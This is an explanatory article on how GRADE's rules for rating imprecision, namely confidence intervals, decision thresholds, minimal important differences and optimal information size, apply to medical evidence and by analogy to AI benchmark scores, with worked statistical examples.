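# Imprecision in AI evaluation results: confidence intervals, sample sizes and decision thresholds

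## GRADE, random error and AI evaluations: the basic ideas

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a shared system that medicine has used for about twenty years to rate how much confidence a body of research evidence deserves. Imprecision, the uncertainty that random error leaves in a result, is one reason to lower a rating. Evaluations of AI models, in which a model answers a set of test questions and gets a score, also have random error, because the questions are often few and chance decides part of the outcome. AI evaluation has no settled way of dealing with this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent practices for AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for public comment that ran to March 2026.

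### What GRADE rates

According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the group began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people who saw shortcomings in existing grading systems, and more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use its method. The main users are guideline panels and systematic reviewers, who gather the studies on a question and pool the results where they can. They rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because it may be much better for deaths than for side effects.

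GRADE users rate the certainty of evidence, which the GRADE Working Group defines as the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a particular threshold or within a particular range. A rating therefore applies to a specific conclusion, and the same trials can support "this drug prevents some deaths" with high certainty and "this drug prevents at least one death per hundred patients" with lower certainty.

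GRADE has four levels of certainty, which BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains. High certainty means that the raters are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and moderate certainty means that they believe it is probably close. At low certainty the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and at very low certainty it probably is. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suggest how to word each level for patients and doctors. A treatment "improves" an outcome at high certainty, "likely improves" it at moderate certainty and "may improve" it at low certainty, while at very low certainty the reviewers are very uncertain. The article is part of a seven-part restatement of GRADE. Guyatt (2025) explains in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that two decades of separate papers had left the guidance poorly organised and partly out of date.

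Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens without assigning treatments, normally starts at low. Raters then look for five kinds of problem. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets these out for people writing reviews for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. The right-hand column below is a loose analogy and is not part of GRADE.

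| Reason for rating down | In medicine | A rough counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the design or conduct of the studies may distort the result | The test answers leaked into the model's training data |
| Inconsistency | Studies give widely differing results and nobody can explain why | A model does well on one coding test and badly on a similar one |
| Indirectness | The patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those that the decision concerns | Exam questions stand in for a job |
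| Imprecision | Few participants or few events leave a wide range of plausible values | The test has few items |
| Publication bias | Investigators hold back studies because of their results | A developer publishes only its flattering scores |

GRADE ratings require judgment. BMJ Best Practice says that two people can reasonably rate the same evidence differently. GRADE's structure is meant to make each of them show where they changed the certainty level.

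### Items, runs and scores

An AI evaluation resembles a clinical trial, with questions in place of patients. The model attempts each question or task, called an item, and a grader marks the attempt. The grader may be an answer key, a program that executes the model's code, a person, or a second model with a marking scheme. The score is the average mark, usually the share of items the model solved. Evaluators use "run" to mean either one attempt at one item or one pass through the whole evaluation. Evaluations vary widely in size. HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has 164 items, while MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning, has 5,000.

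Nobody buys a model for the sake of those 164 Python problems. The buyer wants to know how well the model writes Python. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats an evaluation as an experiment, and its items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen stock of possible questions. The score on the test is an estimate of the average that the model would reach over the whole stock. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary from the AI developer where Miller works, calls this stock the "question universe". (A score can also stand for the fixed list of questions alone, and NIST, as ExecutiveGov reported, keeps the two apart as "generalized accuracy" and "benchmark accuracy".)

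Chance enters twice. A different draw of items would have been a little easier or harder for this model. And the model itself may answer the same question differently on two occasions, since language models commonly choose their words with some randomness. Miller writes the score on item *i* as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the average that the model would get on that item over endless attempts, and ε_i is the luck of the single attempt. Take an item that a model solves seven times in ten. Its x_i is 0.7, but one attempt can only score 1 or 0, so ε_i is either +0.3 or −0.7. Over many items the good and bad luck largely cancel. How completely they cancel depends on the number of items.

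### Standard error and confidence interval

Suppose that a model solves 60 of 100 items. Had the evaluators drawn another 100 from the same stock, it might have solved 57, or 66. The standard error measures this scatter: it is the standard deviation that the score would show if someone repeated the whole exercise many times. Where each item scores either 1 or 0, Miller estimates it from the score *s* and the number of items *n*:

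standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The term s(1 − s) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, and the square root turns it back into the units of the score. For 60 of 100 the sum is √(0.60 × 0.40/100) = √0.0024, or about 0.049. The standard error is 4.9 percentage points. (If the grader gives partial credit, the variance of the marks across items takes the place of s(1 − s).)

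The standard error gives a confidence interval for the score. According to the central limit theorem, averages over many independent items roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 60 ± 9.6, or about 50% to 70%. A model with a true rate of 53% or 67% could plausibly score 60% on this test.

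The "95%" describes the method over many uses. If a hundred teams each drew their own 100 items and computed an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value, and no team could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of them. The share of intervals that actually contain the true value is the method's coverage. Coverage can fall below 95% if the test has very few items, or if the items come in related groups and so are not independent.

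Because n sits under a square root, precision is expensive. Four times as many items cut the standard error, and with it the width of the interval, by half:

| Items | Standard error at a score of 60% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 points | 41% to 79% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 55% to 65% |
| 1,600 | 1.2 points | 58% to 62% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 59% to 61% |

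Narrowing the interval from roughly ten points on each side to one takes a hundred times as many items. By the same formula, a score of 60% on HumanEval is uncertain by 7.5 points on each side, compared with 1.4 points for the same score on MATH. The score itself has a smaller effect than the number of items. The interval is widest at 50% and narrows towards 0% and 100%. A score of 90 out of 100, for example, has a standard error of 3 points.

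### Errors that more items do not cure

The random error discussed so far raises a score on one occasion and lowers it on another, whereas systematic error shifts it in the same direction every time. The best-known source of systematic error in AI evaluations is leaked test answers. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that keeps its test data from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it does so because having benchmark data in a model's training data inflates the measured performance.

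A larger test does not correct errors caused by leaked items or faulty grading. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a large stock of problems, but a tenth of the test items were in its training data with their answers, and it gets all of those right. Its expected score is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64%. On a test of 100 items, a score of 64% has an interval of about 55% to 73%, which includes the true 60%. On a test of 10,000 items with the same proportion of leaks, the interval narrows to about 63% to 65% and excludes the true value, so the larger test gives the more misleading interval. A faulty grader has the same effect in the other direction. If it rejects one correct answer in ten, this model (without the leak) will score around 54%, and extra items will only narrow the interval around 54%.

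The formula for the standard error has no term for any of this. A narrow interval is therefore a poor guide to overall certainty, and GRADE raters deal with systematic error under risk of bias or another heading. In an example from the Cochrane handbook, covering six studies with 1,246 participants, passengers who wore compression stockings on long flights had swelling scores 4.7 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 4.9. Despite this precision, Schünemann and colleagues show the evidence as low certainty, two levels below high, because nobody had validated the swelling measure and the assessment was not blind.

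### Precise enough for which conclusion?

Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision it informs. Consider again the model that scored 60 of 100, and two firms that might use it to sort customer complaints. The first firm would gain from any model that handles more than 40% of cases like those on the test. The whole interval, 50% to 70%, lies above 40%, so as far as random error goes, this firm can go ahead. The second firm needs 55% to cover its costs, which falls inside the interval. The same result is too imprecise for this firm because it is consistent with both a model worth having and one that loses money.

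GRADE raters reason in this way about treatments. Guyatt and colleagues use the example of a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, in which the drugs led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The estimate is precise enough to conclude that corticosteroids prevent some deaths, because the interval excludes zero. It is also precise enough to conclude that the benefit is important if the smallest reduction that would matter to patients is 5 deaths per 1,000. If that threshold is 10, however, the interval includes effects too small to matter, and raters would lower their certainty in an important benefit, even though the trial results are the same. Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about how many deaths a treatment must prevent to be worth its burdens, which can't be derived from statistics.

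### One model's score and a difference between two treatments

The comparison with medicine is weak in one respect, because GRADE usually deals with differences, while an AI evaluation often yields one score from one model on one test. *Core GRADE*, Clarity Research's question-and-answer page for users of the 2025 version, describes GRADE's purpose as "paired comparisons of treatments". The typical input is a difference in outcome between two groups of patients, pooled from several trials.

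Having only one score need not prevent a rating. The same page advises a reviewer who has found only a single small trial to rate it anyway, because people considering a treatment need to know how certain the evidence is "however many studies are available". The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem. A difference between treatments can be judged against the null, the value that means no difference, but a score of 60% has no such natural reference point. Miller remarks that a score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly beside the scores of other models. Anyone judging whether an interval of 50% to 70% is precise enough therefore needs a threshold from outside the evaluation, such as a break-even point, the performance of human experts on the same items, or a limit in a safety policy, and must be ready to defend it.

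In medicine, one group is sometimes enough. Schünemann and colleagues note that a large, representative series of patients who had a colonoscopy can provide high-certainty evidence of how often the procedure perforates the bowel. No control group is needed because doctors already know that the bowel almost never perforates by itself. A single model's score can also be enough when the comparison value is near zero and well established, as with a task that no earlier system and no unaided novice has managed. For most evaluations, though, the comparison value is an estimate with its own error.

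## Rating down when a confidence interval crosses a threshold

GRADE raters judge imprecision mainly by comparing a confidence interval with a threshold. When the whole interval lies on one side, they usually leave the certainty of evidence as it is, and when the interval crosses the threshold, they rate down. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt and colleagues set out the current procedure, which has four steps:

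1. Choose a threshold, either the null or the minimal important difference (MID).
2. Use the point estimate, the single best estimate of the effect, to fix the claim to rate.
3. Check whether the 95% confidence interval of the absolute effect crosses the threshold.
4. If it does, decide whether to rate down by one level or two.

(Raters also check the sample size when an effect is implausibly large, even if the interval is clear of the threshold.)

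### Choosing the threshold

A rater who chooses the null wants to know whether the treatment has any effect. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when its interval excludes the null. A rater who chooses the MID wants to know whether the effect is big enough to matter to patients. Researchers have estimated the MID for some outcomes. Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues report in *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null* that it is between one and two points on a ten-point pain scale. For deaths or heart attacks, raters usually have to set a value themselves.

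Systematic reviewers may prefer the null as the threshold because evidence about what patients value is scarce. They may also think that a guideline panel, which can consult more people, is better placed to decide which effects are important. But even a tiny effect can meet this threshold. A drug that prevents one death in 100,000 patients is on the same side of the null as a drug that prevents one in ten.

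An MID concerns one outcome at a time. Guideline panels can instead use a decision threshold that also accounts for side effects, cost and inconvenience. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2011), in *GRADE guidelines 6. Rating the quality of evidence*, describe a hypothetical drug that reduces the risk of a major stroke by 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.0. At the point estimate, doctors must treat 77 patients for a year to prevent one stroke. If the drug is safe, convenient and fairly cheap, a panel might recommend it even for a reduction of 0.5 points, which means treating 200 patients to prevent one stroke. The whole interval is above 0.5, so the result is precise enough.

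Now suppose the drug has serious toxic effects, and the panel wants a reduction of at least 1 point to justify them. The interval includes smaller reductions, so the panel rates down for imprecision. The estimate of 1.3 is still above the threshold, so the panel can recommend the drug, but only weakly. Side effects therefore raise the precision a panel needs in the stroke results, even though they don't affect the number of strokes.

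The choice of MID can change a rating in the same way. In the review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the end of the interval closest to no effect was 6 fewer deaths per 1,000. If the evidence has no other problems, raters who set the MID at 5 can write that the drugs have an important benefit, but raters who set it at 10 can write only that the drugs "likely" have one, because the interval crosses that threshold.

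Even a very large trial can be too imprecise for a decision. The only trial that compared clopidogrel with aspirin in patients at risk of vascular events enrolled 19,185 people. Major events occurred in 939 patients on clopidogrel and 1,021 on aspirin, a relative risk of 0.91 with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 0.99. The interval excludes a relative risk of 1, which would mean no effect, so it supports the conclusion that clopidogrel has some benefit. At the weaker end of the interval, however, clopidogrel would prevent only 1% of the events, or about 6 per 10,000 patients given the event rate of 5.83% on aspirin. Guyatt and colleagues judged in 2011 that panels would not recommend a costly drug for so small a benefit, and that the evidence should therefore be rated down one level.

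### Absolute and relative effects

Raters compare absolute effects, such as deaths per 1,000 patients, with the threshold. A treatment that halves a risk might lower it from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, and patients will not value the two equally. For a yes-or-no outcome, raters calculate the absolute effect and its confidence interval by applying the pooled relative risk and each end of its interval to patients' risk without the treatment.

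The same trials can therefore be precise enough for one group of patients and too imprecise for another. Suppose a treatment has a relative risk of death of 0.8, with an interval from 0.7 to 0.9, and the MID is 10 deaths per 1,000. If 200 in 1,000 patients would die without the treatment, it prevents 40 of those deaths, with an interval from 20 to 60, which is entirely above the MID. If only 60 in 1,000 would die, it prevents 12, with an interval from 6 to 18, which crosses the MID.

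With rare outcomes, relative effects can make evidence look much worse than it is. A review of two malaria treatments found 34 serious adverse events in more than 2,700 patients. The relative risk was 1.08, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.08, or from almost half the risk to about double. The reviewers rated the evidence down two levels. In absolute terms, the interval ran only from 6 fewer to 14 more events per 1,000 patients, and few of the events did lasting harm. Under the 2011 guidance, those figures would not justify rating down two levels and might not justify rating down at all.

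### Claims of little or no effect

Raters use the point estimate to choose which claim to assess. If the estimate is larger than the MID, they rate their certainty that the effect is important. If it is smaller, they rate their certainty that the treatment has "little to no effect". This second claim has two thresholds, the MID for benefit and the MID for harm, and the whole interval must lie between them.

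Raters who started with the null as the threshold may have to change the claim when the estimate is close to zero. Zeng and colleagues point out that otherwise a very narrow interval around zero would count as imprecise merely because it includes zero, even though it is good evidence that the treatment makes hardly any difference. They propose switching to the claim of little or no effect and comparing the interval with the MIDs on either side.

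Two of their examples show that a review with more patients can still be the less precise one for making a decision. A review of exercises for knee pain included only 122 patients and found a difference of 0.03 points on the ten-point pain scale, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.76. Both ends are well within the MID of one to two points, so raters would not rate down. A review of blood pressure targets included 9,595 patients and found no difference in deaths, with an interval from 10 fewer to 10 more per 1,000. If the MID is about 5 deaths per 1,000, this evidence is imprecise, because the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Even a small difference in deaths matters, and ruling one out requires very many patients.

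Suppose an AI developer reports that a cheaper model performs as well as its predecessor. The measured difference is 0 points, with a confidence interval from −7 to +7, and a loss of 3 points would matter to users. The evaluation is too imprecise to support the claim because the interval includes losses of more than 3 points.

### One level, two or three

When an interval crosses the threshold, raters lower the certainty by at least one level. Guyatt and colleagues recommend lowering it by two if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Their example is a review of treatment for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, in which patients on a reduced dose of corticosteroids had 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 than those on the standard dose, with a 95% interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. Both ends of the interval exceed the minimal important difference (MID)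 of 10 per 1,000, so the reduced dose could plausibly prevent or cause an important number of deaths.

Raters can check their decision against the wording that goes with each level. Here, rating down one level means saying that the lower dose "likely" results in an important reduction in deaths, while rating down two means saying that it "may" do so. Guyatt and colleagues prefer "may" when the interval extends to 36 extra deaths, which again supports rating down two levels. The check is somewhat circular, since in GRADE the level is supposed to determine the wording. It probably helps because an overconfident sentence is easier to recognise than a wrong number of levels.

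*GRADE Guidance 34* (Zeng, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2022) contains more worked cases. The table shows four of them, assuming that imprecision is the only problem with the evidence.

| Treatment and outcome | Difference per 100 patients (95% interval) | MID per 100 | Levels down | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corticosteroids for sepsis: deaths | 2.2 fewer (4.1 fewer to 0 fewer) | 0.5 | One | Likely an important reduction |
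| Corticosteroids for sepsis: deaths within about a month | 1.8 fewer (4.1 fewer to 0.8 more) | 0.5 | Two | May be an important reduction |
| Thyroid hormone for mild thyroid deficiency: cardiovascular events | 0.6 fewer (2.8 fewer to 3.6 more) | 1.5 | Two | May have little or no effect |
| Corticosteroids for sepsis: strokes | 0.5 more (0.3 fewer to 4.3 more) | 1 | Two | May have little or no effect |

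The two results for deaths from sepsis have similar estimates, and their confidence intervals have the same favourable end. The first interval stops at zero, so even if doctors were wrong to believe in the benefit, the drug would not be increasing deaths. The second extends to 0.8 extra deaths per 100, which is more than the MID, so the evidence is rated down another level.

The confidence interval for strokes crosses only the MID for harm, but it extends well past it, to 4.3 extra strokes per 100 patients. Given how much patients care about strokes and how large the possible harm is, Zeng and colleagues would not be comfortable writing that corticosteroids "likely" have little or no effect on strokes.

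Rating down three levels takes evidence from high certainty to very low. *GRADE Guidance 34* reserves this for intervals so wide that the two ends would lead to very different conclusions, such as a large benefit and a large harm. In a review of ultrasound treatment for fractures, treated patients returned to work 5 days later than untreated ones, with an interval from 15 days earlier to 20 days later. Raters who regard 15 days as an important benefit would rate down two levels. Raters who regard both ends as large effects would rate down three and state only that they are uncertain about the effect. *GRADE guidance 35* (Schünemann, Neumann and colleagues, 2022) labels the concerns that correspond to one, two and three levels as serious, very serious and extremely serious. *Core GRADE 2* covers only the choice between one and two levels.

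The same reasoning applies when comparing two AI models. Suppose a company would switch to a new model for a gain of 3 percentage points on its own test cases, and a loss of 3 points would do real damage. If the new model scores 6 points higher, with an interval from 1 to 11, it is likely better by a useful margin. If the interval runs from −4 to 16, the new model may be better by a useful margin, but it may also be worse by enough to do real damage.

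### The 2022 change for systematic reviews

Before 2022, GRADE had different rules for guideline panels and systematic reviewers. Panels compared the interval with a decision threshold. Reviewers first checked whether the studies together had as many patients as one adequately powered trial would need, and then looked at the interval. If it included the null, they rated down when it also included an appreciable benefit or harm, for which the 2011 guidance suggested a default of a 25% relative change. Guyatt and colleagues justified the different rules in 2011 by arguing that panels have to weigh benefits against harms, whereas reviewers should leave such value judgements to others.

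*GRADE Guidance 34* gave both groups the same main rule, comparing the confidence interval with a threshold, and kept the sample-size test for implausibly large effects. After almost a decade of experience, Zeng and colleagues concluded that reviews are most useful when their authors relate the results to thresholds, because clinicians find this approach intuitive. They also wanted raters to consider rating down by two or three levels more often when an interval goes well beyond the threshold.

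Reviewers and panels differ in how much they consider when setting a threshold. In what GRADE calls a minimally contextualised approach, which is typical of reviews, raters consider one outcome at a time and use the null or the MID as the threshold. In a partially contextualised approach, raters divide the effects on one outcome into trivial, small, moderate and large, and each boundary between these ranges is a threshold. In a fully contextualised approach, a panel weighs all the important outcomes together and sets a threshold for recommending the treatment.

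*GRADE guidance 35*, which the GRADE Working Group approved in October 2021, uses these boundaries to decide how many levels to rate down the evidence. Core GRADE has since dropped the boundaries for moderate and large effects from its main procedure. Guyatt and colleagues explain that users had found these extra boundaries difficult, and they judge that the boundaries add little of importance to the ratings.

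### Objections to the rule

The 2011 argument for sparing reviewers value judgements is still an objection to the current rule, because a reviewer who sets an MID makes one on behalf of every reader. Zeng and colleagues replied in 2022 that good reviews inevitably involve some value judgements and that reviewers should label them. Using the null as the threshold only partly avoids the problem, since raters need at least a rough idea of the MID to recognise that an estimate is close to zero.

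Raters do not always have to name an exact MID. In the vasculitis example, they can agree that 36 extra deaths per 1,000 would be an important harm without agreeing on the smallest number that would be. They can also use a range of plausible MIDs, as Zeng and colleagues suggest in their article on the null. If the estimate is above the largest plausible MID, raters who started with the null as their threshold keep the claim that the treatment has an effect. If it is below the smallest, they switch to the claim of little or no effect. If it is within the range, they may make either claim, provided they explain why.

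More seriously, raters who have already seen the results could pick the threshold that produces the rating they want. In the pneumonia review, any MID below 6 deaths per 1,000 avoids a lower rating. Zeng and colleagues recommend that authors who start with the null state in the review's protocol that they may switch the claim, and Hultcrantz (2017) recommends that raters specify the thresholds or ranges they use. Disclosure lets readers who disagree compare the published interval with their own threshold, but only fixing the threshold in advance prevents raters from choosing a convenient one.

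Another objection is that imprecision is a matter of degree, but the rule treats it as a yes-or-no question. Guyatt and colleagues conceded this point in 2011. They advised raters to record when a decision was a "close call" and to consider this alongside GRADE's other reasons for rating down. If imprecision and risk of bias are both borderline and the evidence is otherwise sound, raters should lower the certainty by one level in total, whereas applying the rules mechanically might lower it by two levels or none.

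This advice helps when there are two close calls to combine, but less when there is only one. With an MID of 5 deaths per 1,000, an interval that ends at 5.1 fewer leaves the certainty high, and one that ends at 4.9 fewer reduces it to moderate. Readers won't know how similar the two results are unless the raters add a note or the readers check the intervals themselves.

Anttila, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Conclusiveness resolves the conflict between quality of evidence and imprecision in GRADE*, objected to the term "imprecision". In statistics a precise estimate has little scatter, but under GRADE's rule a narrow interval can get a worse rating than a wide one. For example, with the null as the threshold, raters would accept a result of 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 with an interval from 38 fewer to 2 fewer, but rate down a result of 6 fewer with an interval from 14 fewer to 2 more,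 which is less than half as wide (unless they considered 6 deaths too few to matter and changed the claim they were rating). GRADE then defined quality of evidence as confidence that the true effect lies close to the estimate, so these ratings made little sense. Anttila and colleagues proposed using "conclusiveness" for whether an interval excludes a threshold.

GRADE kept the word "imprecision", but in 2017, as Zeng and colleagues recount, the working group adopted its present definition of certainty, which refers to a threshold or range. Under this definition the lower rating is reasonable, because the narrower interval leaves open whether the treatment saves any lives. The older wording is still used, for instance in BMJ Best Practice's explanation of the four levels, so the confusion can still arise.

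### Separating imprecision from inconsistency

Raters can also penalise the same problem twice. In GRADE, inconsistency (unexplained disagreement between studies) is a separate reason for rating down, but it often widens the confidence interval too, depending on the statistical model reviewers use to pool the studies.

A fixed-effect model assumes that all the studies estimate one true effect and differ only by chance. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary from study to study. If v_i is the squared standard error of study *i*, and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies, the standard errors of the pooled estimate are

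fixed-effect: √(1 / Σ(1/v_i))

random-effects: √(1 / Σ(1/(v_i + τ²)))

Only the random-effects formula contains τ², the variance of the true effects between studies, so only its interval widens when the studies disagree. If five trials each have a standard error of 10 deaths per 1,000 and show 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 on average, the fixed-effect standard error is √(100/5), or about 4.5, and the 95% interval runs from 29 fewer to 11 fewer. If the true effects vary between trials with a standard deviation of 15, τ² is 225. The random-effects standard error is √((100 + 225)/5), or about 8.1, and the interval runs from 36 fewer to 4 fewer.

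With an MID of 10, the random-effects interval crosses the threshold and the fixed-effect interval does not. A rater who sees only the random-effects interval might rate down twice, once for imprecision and once for inconsistency, even though disagreement between trials causes both. Zeng and colleagues warn raters about this double counting. The same can happen with an average over several AI benchmarks. If a new model gains 10 points on one coding test and loses 2 on another, the disagreement between tests widens a random-effects interval, and adding items to each test will not remove that disagreement.

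In August 2026 Sousa-Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision*, proposed a way to separate the two. They took 8,703 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews, each with at least five studies, and recalculated every one with both models. They then counted how many of the boundaries between trivial, small, moderate and large effects each interval crossed:

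| Boundaries crossed by the 95% interval | Fixed-effect model | Random-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| One | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| Two | 9.7% | 27.4% |
| Three or more | 1.7% | 16.4% |

About 44% of the random-effects intervals crossed two or more boundaries, compared with 11% of the fixed-effect intervals. A rater who attributed every crossing to imprecision would therefore often mistake disagreement between studies for imprecision. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues suggest judging imprecision by the number of boundaries the fixed-effect interval crosses, and counting any further boundaries the random-effects interval crosses towards inconsistency.

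In one of their examples, six studies of metformin and the contraceptive pill in women with polycystic ovary syndrome, with 199 participants in all, had similar results for body mass index. The difference was 0.45 standard deviations under both the fixed-effect and random-effects models, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.74 that crosses two boundaries. The method suggests rating down two levels for imprecision and none for inconsistency. In another example, six studies of drugs for panic disorder, with 458 participants, had inconsistent results for the frequency of attacks. The fixed-effect interval, from −0.19 to 0.18, crosses no boundary, while the random-effects interval, from −0.24 to 0.49, crosses two. The method suggests not rating down for imprecision, and rating down up to two levels for inconsistency if nobody can explain the differences between the studies.

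The metformin result also shows that the version of GRADE can affect the rating. Core GRADE uses only the MID, which corresponds to the boundary between trivial and small effects. The interval crosses that threshold and includes no harm, so a Core GRADE rater would probably rate down one level, whereas the new method suggests two.

Across the whole sample, about 47% of the meta-analyses had high inconsistency with low to moderate imprecision, and only 4% had the reverse. These shares may not hold for Cochrane reviews in general, because the sample excluded the 58% of Cochrane's meta-analyses that have fewer than five studies. Comparing the two intervals can also understate inconsistency. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues advise a further check with the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall, if that interval crosses at least four more boundaries than the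 random-effects interval. The method is a proposal and not yet GRADE guidance, and nobody has tested whether it makes raters agree more often.

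## The optimal information size: when a clear result rests on too little data

Under GRADE, raters usually do not downgrade evidence for imprecision if the confidence interval lies wholly on one side of the threshold. The exception is a very large effect based on few patients or events, because such effects often shrink or vanish when researchers collect more data. In that case, raters compare the sample size with the optimal information size (OIS), the number of participants that a single adequately powered trial of the same question would need.

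### A large effect from twenty events

*The effect of bisoprolol on perioperative mortality and myocardial infarction* (1999) reported a trial of the beta-blocker bisoprolol, a heart drug, in 112 high-risk patients having blood vessel surgery. Within 30 days, 2 of the 59 patients on bisoprolol had died of cardiac causes or had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 18 of the 53 in the control group. The relative risk was 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.41. Even the weaker end of that interval is a 59% reduction in risk, which would persuade almost any guideline panel.

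Guyatt and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that the result depends on very few events. If five of those events had happened in the bisoprolol group instead of the control group, the counts would be 7 of 59 and 13 of 53. The relative risk would be 0.48, with an interval from about 0.21 to 1.12, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

This exercise does not show that chance could easily have moved five events, since the original interval already allows for ordinary sampling error. The interval does not account for two stronger reasons to doubt the result. The effect was much larger than the effect of beta-blockers in other situations, and the investigators stopped the trial early because the results looked so good.

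Later evidence was much less favourable. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a review of meta-analyses, found that beta-blockers prevented some heart attacks around non-cardiac surgery but increased deaths and strokes. This agreed with POISE, a trial with 8,351 patients. Random error may not be the whole explanation, however, and sample-size rules cannot detect falsified data. According to *Assessment and Management of Ischaemic Heart Disease in Non-Cardiac Surgery*, the bisoprolol trial is now suspected of containing falsified information. NEJM's blog described a 2011 misconduct scandal centred on the principal investigator of this group of trials, though the university's inquiry did not examine the bisoprolol trial itself.

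### Why early results exaggerate

Magnesium is a cleaner example. By 1990, seven small trials with 1,266 patients suggested that intravenous magnesium after a heart attack roughly halved deaths, with a relative risk of 0.48 and an interval from 0.26 to 0.88. According to *Misleading meta-analysis*, an updated analysis in 1993 called for doctors to adopt the treatment without delay. Two years later ISIS-4, a trial with 58,050 patients, found no benefit, with a relative risk of 1.05 and an interval from 0.99 to 1.12. Guyatt and colleagues list similar reversals for nitrates after a heart attack and for aspirin against high blood pressure in pregnancy.

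A short calculation shows how this can happen even when everyone is honest. Suppose that a drug really lowers the risk of death from 20% to 15%, and that many teams test it with 100 patients in each group. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85)/100) ≈ 5.4 percentage points

The interval excludes zero only if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 10.5 points. The true difference is 5 points, so about 15% of the teams will get a clear result in the drug's favour by chance, and all of them will overstate the benefit at least twofold. With 900 patients in each group, a difference of 3.5 points is enough, so a team can get a clear result without overstating the benefit.

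Readers who hear mainly about the clear results will therefore overestimate the drug's effect. Trials stopped early for benefit have the same bias, because a lucky run of data triggers the stop. AI developers make a similar selection if they try many training methods on a small test and announce the best.

Guyatt and colleagues' second reason for distrusting small trials is that randomisation may leave one group with sicker patients. This adds less than it seems to, because a properly calculated confidence interval already allows for chance imbalance, on average over many trials, but not for people paying most attention to the trials with the most striking results.

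### Calculating the OIS

Pogue and Yusuf (1997), in *Cumulating evidence from randomized trials*, developed the optimal information size for reviewers who add trials to a pooled analysis as they appear and must decide when the evidence is convincing. *Overcoming the limitations of current meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials* states that a definitive meta-analysis should meet at least the standards of one well-designed, adequately powered trial.

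Others preferred to count events. *Strengths and limitations of meta-analysis* (Flather, Farkouh and colleagues) advised caution about any meta-analysis with fewer than 200 events, however extreme its statistical significance. *Arriving at a bottom line for evidence quality* (Guyatt, Kunz and Oxman) proposed a preliminary GRADE rule that let reviewers choose between the OIS and a minimum of just over 300 events.

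For a yes-or-no outcome, the OIS comes from the usual sample-size formula for comparing two proportions:

n per group = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the event rate in the control group and p₂ is the rate under treatment if the assumed effect is real. The false-positive rate α is normally 5%, so z_α/2 = 1.96. The probability of missing a real effect, β, is normally 20% (a statistical power of 80%), so z_β = 0.84. The square brackets contain the sum of the two groups' variances for a single patient's outcome. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients.

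Take a control rate of 20% and a relative reduction of 25%, which brings the rate down to 15%. Then

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025 ≈ 900

The OIS is about 1,800 patients in all. Guyatt and colleagues read about 2,000 from their 2011 chart for the same case. From a companion chart they read about 325 events, close to the 315 or so that the formula implies, so the gap in patients is probably just rounding. (The success rates of two AI models also fit this formula, although a paired comparison usually needs fewer items.)

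The OIS varies greatly with the control rate and the assumed effect. These totals for both groups come from the same formula:

| Control event rate | 20% relative reduction | 25% relative reduction | 30% relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13,500 | 8,400 | 5,700 |
| 20% | 2,900 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 40% | 1,100 | 700 | 480 |

In 2011 Guyatt and colleagues applied the OIS to a review of preventive antibiotics for patients with neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells. The antibiotics appeared to cut deaths from infection by 62% (relative risk 0.38, interval 0.21 to 0.69). But only one of the eight contributing studies was statistically significant on its own, and the review had just 69 events in 1,022 patients. For a control rate of 6.9% and an assumed reduction of 25%, the article gives an OIS of 6,400 patients, about six times the actual sample.

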